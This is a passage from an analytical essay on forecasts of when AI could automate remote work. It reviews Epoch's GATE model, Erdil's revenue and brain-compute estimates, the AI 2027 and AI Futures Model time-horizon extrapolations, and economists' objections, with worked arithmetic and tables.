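The table shows different levels of automation under the default settings. The last two columns show effective labor relative to that in an economy with no automation, assuming unlimited AI labor on every task AI can do.

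| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest training run needed, without extra inference | Largest training run needed, with maximum inference | Effective labor if displaced workers cannot change tasks | Effective labor if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1e31.8 | 1e29.3 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 1e33.2 | 1e30.7 | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 70% | 1e34.5 | 1e32.0 | 6.4 times | 21 times |
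| 90% | 1e35.8 | 1e33.3 | 35 times | 345 times |
| 100% | 1e36.5 | 1e34.0 | no limit | no limit |

In GATE, unlimited AI labor on half of all tasks raises effective labor less than sixfold, even if every displaced worker finds another task. Effective labor remains limited until AI can do every task.

Growth can still accelerate long before then. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only about 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year required automating 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who had both worked on the model, were surprised by how early growth accelerated.

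Under the formula, going from 10% to 30% automation can raise output by about half if workers can change tasks, even with no additional ordinary capital. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 4% a year, but over two years it is 23% a year. In GATE, this step takes only 1.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or little more than a year of growth at the recent rate. The early acceleration therefore depends on many tasks becoming automatable in quick succession and on employers using AI for them without delay.

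### The default run and its assumptions

When Epoch released *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that even with modest returns to research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Most of this investment would come before AI generated much revenue.

The default run is much more extreme in its first years. It gives world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. It also gives an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, almost a quarter of world output, compared with the about $200 billion that major AI companies spent in 2024.

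Epoch AI presents such figures as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own view of the future, and recommends using GATE to study general patterns. There are also technical reasons to distrust individual numbers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* later described GATE as having more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and optional features that can make the simulation unstable.

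The planner invests so much because it is certain that full automation is possible. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would redirect much of this to AI, so a planner who knew it would happen could justify spending trillions to bring the date forward. Epoch therefore added an option to make the planner uncertain about the highest share of tasks AI will ever be able to do. Potlogea and Ho used it to set a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They also reduced the returns to research, since developers capture only part of the benefit from their discoveries. With both changes, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to 15%, which is still far above what companies were spending.

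Potlogea and Ho took the remaining difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they acknowledged that investors might see flaws in the model. The second explanation seems more convincing, because the feature makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go but not about how much compute it will take, which is one of the least certain numbers in the model. An investor who thought full automation might need 1e41 eFLOP would have much less reason to spend trillions in 2025. The feature also doesn't change the outcome, because the true share of tasks that can be automated is always the highest the planner considers possible.

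A third optional change prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three changes, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to East Asia's fastest growth in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30% a year around full automation.

GATE has no separate stage for building robots, so enough compute is all it takes to automate mining or nursing. It also leaves out regulation, and its list of tasks never changes, so people cannot move into new kinds of work. These omissions make automation and growth faster. GATE also leaves out anything AI might invent beyond its own hardware and software, which makes automation and growth slower because the rest of the economy's technology stays as it was in 2025.

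### Objections from economists

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Growth that fast would require large average gains across the whole economy, including hand mining in Africa and low-paid cleaning work in India. Benzell argued that even if AI immediately matched people at all mental work, nobody could build the equipment to automate physical work in two years. Studying the model did not persuade either economist.

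They also objected to GATE's use of a single number, ρ, to describe how easily any task substitutes for any other. To set it, users must judge, for example, how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Epoch based its default on estimates by Knoblach and colleagues of how easily capital replaces labor in the US economy, rather than how easily one task replaces another. Benzell advised users to choose a more negative ρ, because the few tasks with no good substitute limit output.

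Epoch considers values as low as −5. At that value, if displaced workers also cannot change tasks, unlimited AI labor on 90% of tasks raises effective labor by only 58%, compared with 35-fold in the table. If they can change tasks, it rises about 16-fold. Potlogea and Ho replied to such objections that even much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in GATE. Judging by the formula, this depends heavily on workers being able to change tasks. GATE's default lets everyone do so instantly, which is too optimistic, though it would be too pessimistic to assume that nobody does.

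Golub thought that keeping ρ constant was itself a problem. An AI system might at first complement experienced staff by doing routine work that makes them more valuable, then later substitute for them or supervise them. He suspected that many of GATE's qualitative results might not hold if ρ could vary in this way. Fradkin gave a simpler reason why automation might add little to output. Software now writes most of the transcript of the podcast on which the two economists discussed GATE, but without that software they would probably not have published a transcript.

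Bottlenecks also explain much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a paper by economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which "weak links" limit production. Coey contrasts the large effects that AI researchers expect with estimates that output will be about 4% higher by 2040. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over a decade, including Epoch's, range from 0.1% to 30%.

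The model's mapping from compute to automated tasks also drew criticism. When Fradkin lowered the gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, and he doubted that anyone knew the right value. Benzell entered the highest compute requirement the website allowed and still got growth of 10% a year by 2030. Because AI never falls short of expectations in the model, the model is a poor guide to whether AI will do so in practice. Users can cap automation at a level such as 80% of tasks, but Epoch AI says that a high cap makes little difference to the path leading up to it.

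Both economists nevertheless valued GATE for helping technologists and economists engage with each other, since its assumptions are explicit enough for either group to dispute. Golub also praised its treatment of computing, including the distinction between better algorithms, which improve every chip already installed, and better chip designs, which help only new chips. Golub knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction.

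### Objections from forecasters with short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected in *Comments from Ryan* that GATE's timeline was too slow. Greenblatt thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that works much faster or better than people, which might speed up research far beyond what the spending formula allows or find ways to build chip factories more quickly. GATE also leaves out the compute that labs use for experiments, which Greenblatt believed was more than they used for training. Even GATE's fast scenario, with settings at the 95th percentile, was less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation.

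Potlogea and Ho accepted that GATE cannot represent AI that improves its own software very rapidly while the economy grows at an ordinary pace. In the model, algorithms could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000%. But they noted that some critics found the model too aggressive and others too conservative, and concluded that people should not be very confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

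GATE's critics mostly object to different parts of the loop, so the fact that they criticize it from both directions does not show that its dates are about right. The economists doubt that automation would raise output so quickly, while Greenblatt doubts that AI progress would depend so heavily on spending and chips. Both could be correct, and AI would then become capable of most work sooner than in GATE while the economy would respond later. Erdil's 2045 date is about what AI can do, so Greenblatt's objection applies to it directly. The economists' objections matter to that date mainly because slower growth would leave less money for the next training run.

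## Erdil's estimates from revenue growth and from the compute of human brains

Erdil reached his own date with much simpler arithmetic than GATE's. In April 2025, he estimated when AI revenue would match the wages people earn for remote work and when the world's AI chips would match the computing power of all human brains.

### The $20 trillion threshold

Labor receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. With output at about $27 trillion a year, the wages for remote work come to:

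$27 trillion × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ $7.4 trillion a year

The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying the US figure by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because a smaller share of jobs elsewhere is suited to remote work. The size of the reduction is a judgment, but the result is plausible because it is 40% of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn worldwide, slightly below the US share. If revenue doubles every year, a threshold of $30 trillion instead of $20 trillion would take only seven months longer to reach.

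A bigger problem is that the threshold assumes customers will pay as much for AI labor as they now pay for human labor. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, full automation would generate only $2 trillion in revenue. Lower prices would probably lead customers to buy more work, which would raise revenue, but nobody knows by how much. The $20 trillion figure therefore makes most sense if AI labor is about as expensive as human labor at first, as Erdil expects.

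### Extending NVIDIA's revenue

Erdil looked at revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. He chose NVIDIA because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

Customers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024. The threshold is 200 times higher, or 7.6 doublings. At roughly one doubling a year, NVIDIA would reach it in seven to eight years, in the early 2030s.

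However, NVIDIA's revenue had grown linearly since early 2023. Its annualized revenue rose by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, the remaining growth would take about 250 years. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic because he expected broad automation to eventually speed up the whole economy, including chip production.

When revenue grows in a straight line, its growth rate halves with every doubling. Erdil's preferred forecast lies between the two extremes, with the growth rate falling by about 30% per doubling. He acknowledged that the exact figure affects the date, but argued that any slowdown would mean waiting several decades.

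That claim is too strong. Suppose revenue starts at $100 billion, growing at a rate of one doubling a year, and the growth rate then falls by a fraction d with each doubling. The time needed for n doublings is:

years = ((1 − d)^(−n) − 1) / (−ln(1 − d))

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years from $100 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 30% | 40 |

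A mild slowdown adds only four years, while Erdil's 30% rule gives a date in the 2060s. The rule would produce a 20-year wait only if revenue started out doubling every six months. The method supports the idea that a slowdown could delay automation by decades, but not the specific date of 2045.

Erdil's main precedent for a slowdown is the Internet. The revenue of Internet companies worldwide grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. Extending that trend in 2000 would have predicted $20 trillion before 2005. Growth instead slowed about tenfold after the dotcom boom, and by 2025 revenue was still below $10 trillion. Erdil counted at most two further doublings, adjusted for inflation. The precedent is a good reason not to assume that rapid growth will continue, but it is a single case, and the Internet did not offer a substitute for most office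 workers.

Erdil's 30% chance of full remote automation within ten years reflects the possibility that growth hardly slows. In the illustration above, reaching $20 trillion in ten years requires the growth rate to fall by less than 7% per doubling.

NVIDIA's revenue is also an indirect measure of automation. When Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that this measure counts the resources going into AI rather than what AI produces. By Erdil's figures, the AI industry earned only tens of billions of dollars a year when its suppliers were selling $100 billion of chips. If AI industry revenue of $25 billion is the starting point, the threshold is almost ten doublings away instead of 7.6.

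Another objection comes from Erdil's own work, and it points toward earlier dates. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, had argued seven weeks before that most of AI's future economic gains would come from tasks it could not yet do. Forecasters who extended present trends would therefore underestimate its impact. Revenue trends have this weakness too, because a new capability can open a market that earlier sales gave no sign of. AI companies' revenue has in fact grown faster since then than almost anyone anticipated, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

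### Matching the world's brains

Erdil also estimated the inference compute needed to automate all remote work. AI still needs more data than people do to learn a skill, and it was becoming slower and more expensive as it took on harder tasks. He inferred that AI would initially need at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do that work now.

If chips keep improving at their usual rate, Erdil expected a dollar to buy about 3e20 FLOP in 20 years. He combined this with spending of $10 trillion a year on data centers, which he called generous:

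3e20 FLOP per dollar × $10 trillion a year = 3e33 FLOP a year ≈ 1e26 FLOP per second

Eight billion human brains, at 1e15 FLOP per second each, perform about 8e24 FLOP per second, which Erdil rounded to 1e25. The chips of 2045 would then have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-center chips could perform 4e21 FLOP per second, about one two-thousandth of the total for human brains.

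The multiplication is correct, but the price assumption now looks cautious. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* implies that the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 9e10 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision Erdil used, or about 8e18 FLOP over a three-year life. Reaching 3e20 FLOP per dollar by 2045 requires improvement of only 20% a year, but Epoch AI measured 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, chips would reach that level by about 2035. This trend covers just three years, though, and much of the gain came from one new generation of NVIDIA chips. The prices also leave out the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.

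The brain estimate is even less certain. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil gave a range of 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per second, because each synapse may fire anywhere from one to 100 times a second. The table below uses a wider range, two OOMs either side of the central estimate. It starts from the world's stock of AI chips at the beginning of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, or 1.5e22 FLOP per second. (The H100 is an NVIDIA chip with about the raw computing power of one brain.)

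On the slower path, compute reaches Erdil's estimate of 1e26 in 2045, which requires growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. On the faster path, compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* found that sales of computing power had grown at this faster rate since 2024.

| FLOP per second in one brain | All human brains | Year chips match them on Erdil's path | Year chips match them at the recent growth rate |
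|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e23 | 2030 | 2028 |
| 1e15 | 1e25 | 2040 | 2033 |
| 1e17 | 1e27 | 2050 | 2038 |

Each change of two orders of magnitude moves the date by ten years on the slower path and by five on the faster one. Erdil's 20-year figure includes the tenfold margin, so even on his path chips match the compute of the brains before 2045. He also compared AI with everyone alive, although his argument concerns only remote workers. The whole labor force is 3.6 billion people, most of whom do not work from a computer, so comparing AI with remote workers alone would give earlier dates.

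The choice of path matters about as much as the brain estimate. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while chips improve by 49% a year, spending on chips must grow by about 70% a year, from roughly $200 billion in 2025 to more than $7 trillion in 2032. The faster path needs almost as much annual spending as Erdil's calculation, but more than a decade sooner. The brain comparison is therefore not fully independent of the revenue forecast, because companies must earn enough from AI to pay for the chips.

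Software improvements, which a count of raw FLOP leaves out, could bring the dates forward. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the chips themselves.

A system that could do every remote task would meet Erdil's definition even if there were only enough chips to run a few million copies, so the event he dates also doesn't require chips to match the compute of every human brain. Erdil described the point when chips overtake brains as a good default for when AI work becomes more important to the economy than human work. That could happen years after AI can first do all remote work.

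In March 2025, Erdil used the brain differently, to estimate how soon developers might find algorithms as good as the brain's. This estimate doesn't require the computing power of the world's chips to match that of its brains. He put a log-uniform prior on the total computation the search would take, with an upper end of 1e45 FLOP, and assumed that developers had already spent between 1e26 and 1e30. A further thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. Erdil halved this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model.

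### What AI labor costs

Erdil expects AI labor to be costly at first because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills evolution has refined over a very long time, such as seeing and moving, are hard to reproduce in AI, while newer ones such as arithmetic are easy. As AI takes over more of what people do well, its advantage over them should shrink. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of research done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent.

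*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. AI researchers tend to discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, and ignore the many tasks that are easy or hard for both. The paper also questions whether abstract reasoning is a separate, recent skill that AI could master without the older abilities it builds on. Even if the paradox holds, it applies less strongly to remote work than to physical work. Erdil expected plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics to be hard to replace, and software engineers to be among the first replaced.

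Erdil also pointed out that in early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, close to world output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. He concluded that AI was not yet far more productive than a typical worker for the computation it used. But competition could also keep revenue close to the cost of the chips, however useful their work is. An H100 that costs $26,000 and lasts three years costs almost $9,000 a year.

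More direct evidence comes from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work replaced. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute software tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer. OpenAI's older o3 model cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord cautioned that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough and might be several times too high.

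In 2026 Redwood Research analyzed METR's data and reached a very different result from Ord's. It found that successful AI runs cost about 3% as much as human labor, and that this share had not risen as models took on longer tasks. Ord had calculated an hourly cost by dividing the budget a model needs to reach its best performance by the length of task it can do half the time. This inflates the hourly cost, because the budget also has to cover some much longer tasks. Redwood instead measured the cost of each successful run, which is closer to what an employer would want to know. Wiblin, who had earlier argued that AI was becoming uneconomical, largely changed his mind in response, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

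The 3% figure leaves out failed runs. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, each completed task costs 6% as much as human labor, not counting the cost of checking the work. Retrying does not always help. Wiblin describes a METR rule of thumb that a model never completes about a third of the tasks at the length where it succeeds half the time. The comparison may also understate AI's relative cost, because METR's human testers were new to the code they worked on. Wiblin thought an experienced employee might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, which would raise the 6% to 60%.

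The sample also includes little of the work that Erdil expected to be expensive. It consists largely of well-specified software tasks, which are among the things AI does best. The sample is evidence against his claim that costs catch up with human wages as tasks get harder, but only within software.

A low price is also compatible with his claim about brains. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, 3% of that is $3.60. An H100 costs about $1 an hour to own, so $3.60 would pay for at most three or four chip-hours per hour of human work, and perhaps only one after electricity and the AI company's profit. AI may therefore use about as much raw computation as a brain and still be cheap, because chips cost so much less than engineers. The average worker worldwide earns only about $7 an hour, so paying $3.60 instead would save much less.

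Prices may rise or fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argued in reply to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, partly because developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted that a shortage of chips would raise the price of the most capable agents. By July 2026, renting an H100 cost 50% more than it had the previous December, even though better chips were available.

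If the 3% ratio held for all remote work, the same amount of work would bring in $600 billion a year instead of $20 trillion. That is 2.6 doublings above what NVIDIA's customers spent on AI chips in 2024. Erdil's higher threshold depends on the remaining tasks being far more expensive to automate than the software tasks in METR's data.

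## The case for full automation within a few years

Erdil expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, with revenue from each advance helping to pay for the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and other forecasters with short timelines expect this to happen faster. They think AI will take over programming at the AI companies first and then the rest of AI research. Research would speed up, and AI would soon gain whatever abilities it still lacked for other remote work. Jobs such as accountant and travel agent would then not have to be automated one occupation at a time.

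In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland told Daniel Filan that fully automated AI research could plausibly bring very rapid progress toward AI that outperforms people at everything. He therefore forecasts the automation of coding first. Kokotajlo's original reasons for expecting full automation soon were more intuitive. In early 2024 he thought that models were already very good at most things except long projects, which require dividing up a problem, noticing mistakes and switching approaches. Developers had done little training on such projects, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough.

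Erdil suspects that AI lacks many other abilities, including some that nobody has noticed yet. Kokotajlo takes seriously that AI learns little on the job and needs far more data than people do, but he doubts that developers must close either gap before AI can automate most AI research. For example, a company could pool the experience of all its deployed agents and retrain its models often. Automated researchers could then work on the remaining gaps. This is a good reply to Erdil's argument if AI research needs fewer of the missing abilities than other remote jobs do, but Erdil doubts that it does.

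### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, OpenBrain, an invented US company, automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI about a year later. The team chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and other members' ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

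The forecast behind the scenario started from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Lifland extended the trend until AI reached the horizon he thought a "superhuman coder" would need. To qualify, the AI had to match a company with 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working 30 times faster.

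To forecast the time from there to superintelligence, the team estimated how long people would take to reach each further milestone without AI, then divided by the speedup from AI. In Lifland's example, three years of human research takes about seven months at five times the normal speed.

The original forecast made a serious error by assuming that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder to make. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) corrected this. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI assistance speeds up research. The rest came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, accounting for the compute that experiments use, and updating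 estimates of the horizon trend. Better modeling changed the team's views more than new evidence did, so later corrections could plausibly move the date by years again.

The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, which only has to replace a company's existing programmers. The model relates time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so progress can slow when companies can no longer expand their compute and staff as quickly, and speed up when AI does more of the research. The required horizon determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the forecast date is when a leading company reaches that amount. The method resembles Cotra's, but it bases the compute requirement on a benchmark instead of the human brain.

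### A worked extrapolation

In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, were doubling every four months. He also thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of tasks that take a person a year, down from his earlier requirement of three years. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than the more commonly used 50% horizon because it requires more reliability.

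If AI had an 80% horizon of one hour in early 2026, the horizon would have to double about 11 times to reach a working year, which is about 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, this would take 44 months, until late 2029.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the doublings to get faster, a pattern they call superexponential growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the months needed for n doublings are:

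months = 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Eleven doublings now take 27 months, which gives mid-2028. This happens to match Kokotajlo's median at the time, although the full model includes much more. After 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, meaning AI can do tasks of any length.

The table compares these two paths with a slower one. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, or seven months.

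| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | mid-2028 | late 2027 | mid-2030 |
| One year | late 2029 | mid-2028 | mid-2032 |
| Three years | early 2030 | mid-2028 | mid-2033 |
| 100 years | late 2031 | late 2028 | mid-2036 |

Kokotajlo has said he doesn't know whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be necessary. This uncertainty changes the date by six years if the doublings stay at seven months, but by only a year if they speed up by 10% each time.

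Lifland's main argument for superexponential growth is that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which ordinary exponential growth can never produce. He also thinks an AI that can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills to complete a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many.

These arguments make an eventual acceleration plausible, but they don't establish when it will begin. Lifland set the rate mostly by judging how difficult different steps would be, and gave some weight to past data. Filan asked whether someone with other intuitions could fit the same data with a horizon that becomes infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland agreed that the forecast depends on people's intuitions and said this is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend they can agree on.

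METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing how much harder or easier each doubling gets in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The effect is larger than in the table, probably because compute growth slows in the full model, which makes the later doublings take longer. METR's own model has eight parameters instead of 33 and still gives 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, so a date in the early 2030s doesn't require every assumption in the AI Futures Model.

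### Other trends that give similar dates

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was already 2x, that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to 20x. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the Automated Coder level around May 2028.

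The starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic employees reported about 4x in an internal survey. Starting from 1.04x delays the date by only two years, to spring 2030, because the gain needs 4.6 extra doublings to catch up. The forecast still assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate.

Like Erdil, AI Futures Project based its forecast on revenue, but it left out the slowdown he assumed. In December 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. AI Futures Project calculated that at that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually leveled off. In its August update, it instead related a leading company's revenue to the ability of its models and guessed how much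 revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had made the estimates. AI Futures Project admitted that its forecasters might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results first.

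### From coding to the rest of remote work

An Automated Coder can't do all AI research, because researchers also need what AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. A shortage of compute for experiments eventually limits how much coding alone can speed up research. Lifland recalled that in the model, even unlimited coding labor speeds up research only about 15-fold. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so the fastest progress in the model comes mainly from improvements in taste.

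In the model, a Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that can replace the programmers and match the best human researcher's taste. The last step before superintelligence is a Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The definition doesn't require enough compute to do all those jobs at once. TED-AI is the milestone closest to Erdil's, which also includes the last 5% of jobs.

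The speed of these steps depends on whether AI improves its own research faster than new discoveries get harder to make. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Growth in compute and help with coding also speed up research, and Lifland's overall estimate was a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder and a 30% chance within one year.

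The team became much more confident in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also thought the new evidence pointed to much shorter timelines.

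Short timelines can still allow several years between milestones, as in Greenblatt's spring 2026 article for Redwood Research. He gave a median of early 2031 for AI research parity, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median for TED-AI was about 3.5 years later, in 2034. He put fully autonomous military activity and industry, including mining, construction and manufacturing, in late 2034. Even these dates are about a decade earlier than Erdil's.

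Greenblatt's medians are 3.5 years apart, which overstates the delay he considers most likely. If AI research reaches parity before 2035, his median wait for TED-AI is about 1.75 years. The gap between the medians is longer because each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up.

The step from research skill to general skill has the least evidence behind it. AI Futures Project described its conversion between the two as very rough. The model doesn't separately examine what AI would need for sales, design or management. It relies on superhuman researchers being able to train AI for such work. That is plausible, but they would still need suitable data and ways to judge success.

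### The objection to high compute requirements

Forecasters with short timelines also reject much of the range of compute requirements that leads to late median dates under broad priors. Kokotajlo argued that the distribution over requirements was both the most subjective part of Cotra's model and the most important to its result. When he replaced it with one he found reasonable and kept Cotra's other inputs, the median was about 2030.

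The highest requirements correspond to extremely wasteful ways of making AI. Evolution, for example, had no goal of producing intelligence and ran the brains of countless animals that contributed nothing to it. Engineers can copy successful designs, measure progress and train AI on human knowledge. If the requirement were 1e40 eFLOP, a training run of 1e36 eFLOP would not be enough, even though it would be 20 billion times larger than GATE's value for early 2025. People who find that hard to believe should put little probability on requirements that high, however uncertain they are about the rest of the range.

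In the earlier illustration, with a log-uniform prior starting at 1e26 eFLOP, lowering the upper end from 1e41 to 1e37 moves the median from 2035 to 2030 without changing the projected growth of compute. The narrower prior still spans 11 orders of magnitude.

This is a strong objection to treating evolution's total as a typical requirement, but it doesn't show that the upper end should be 1e37. Kokotajlo acknowledged that an extreme enough distribution could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. The other inputs also matter more under Cotra's distribution. Cotra's median moves from about 2050 to about 2090 with the much lower forecasts of spending and hardware progress from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

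AI Futures Project regards benchmark trends as better evidence of what full automation requires than comparisons with the brain. Time horizons measure what existing AI can do, unlike estimates of evolution's computation. But forecasters still have to choose the required horizon and the shape of the curve, so the method replaces one subjective estimate with two that are somewhat easier to check.

Models that base their estimates of required compute on the brain can still predict AGI a decade before 2045. Davidson's takeoff model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but according to AI Futures Project, updating it for faster growth in compute and better algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. AI Futures Project put GATE's date at 2034 with median settings.

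### Tasks that are clean and easy to check

Greenblatt's own experiments led him to shorten his timelines but also left him cautious. After spending an hour or two writing instructions, he gave AI two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years of work. The AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. It often made bad decisions, but these seldom ruined the project because it could write tests, run them and fix whatever failed.

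AI did much worse on a research task that involved improving an already well-optimized system. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought it was a half to a third as long as on METR's. A trend measured on clean tasks can therefore make AI look closer to replacing researchers than it is. Most AI research requires either expensive experiments or judgment, and Greenblatt thought judgment was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

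This weakness matters for the short route to automation because the fastest progress in the AI Futures Model depends on research taste. Greenblatt answers that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so AI that works like a very fast engineer with mediocre taste could still speed up that progress a great deal.

Kokotajlo had further doubts about METR's measurements because the people who attempted the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, which complicates comparisons between short and long tasks. Longer tasks are also much more expensive to create and test, and he worried that METR might have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, when forecasters would most need to know whether growth was becoming superexponential.

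Lifland made his December 2025 forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. Since August 2026, they have assumed in their forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would delay AI without showing that they had misjudged the technology.

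## The case that full automation is much further off than 2045

Many economists would consider Erdil's date early, though it is late by the AI industry's standards. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years in AI research, expects human-level AI around 2150. Other skeptics expect AI to add little to output, or to spread through workplaces over many decades. Erdil's forecast covers only what AI can do, so 2045 could still be late enough even if these skeptics are right about output and adoption.

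### Hanson's extrapolations

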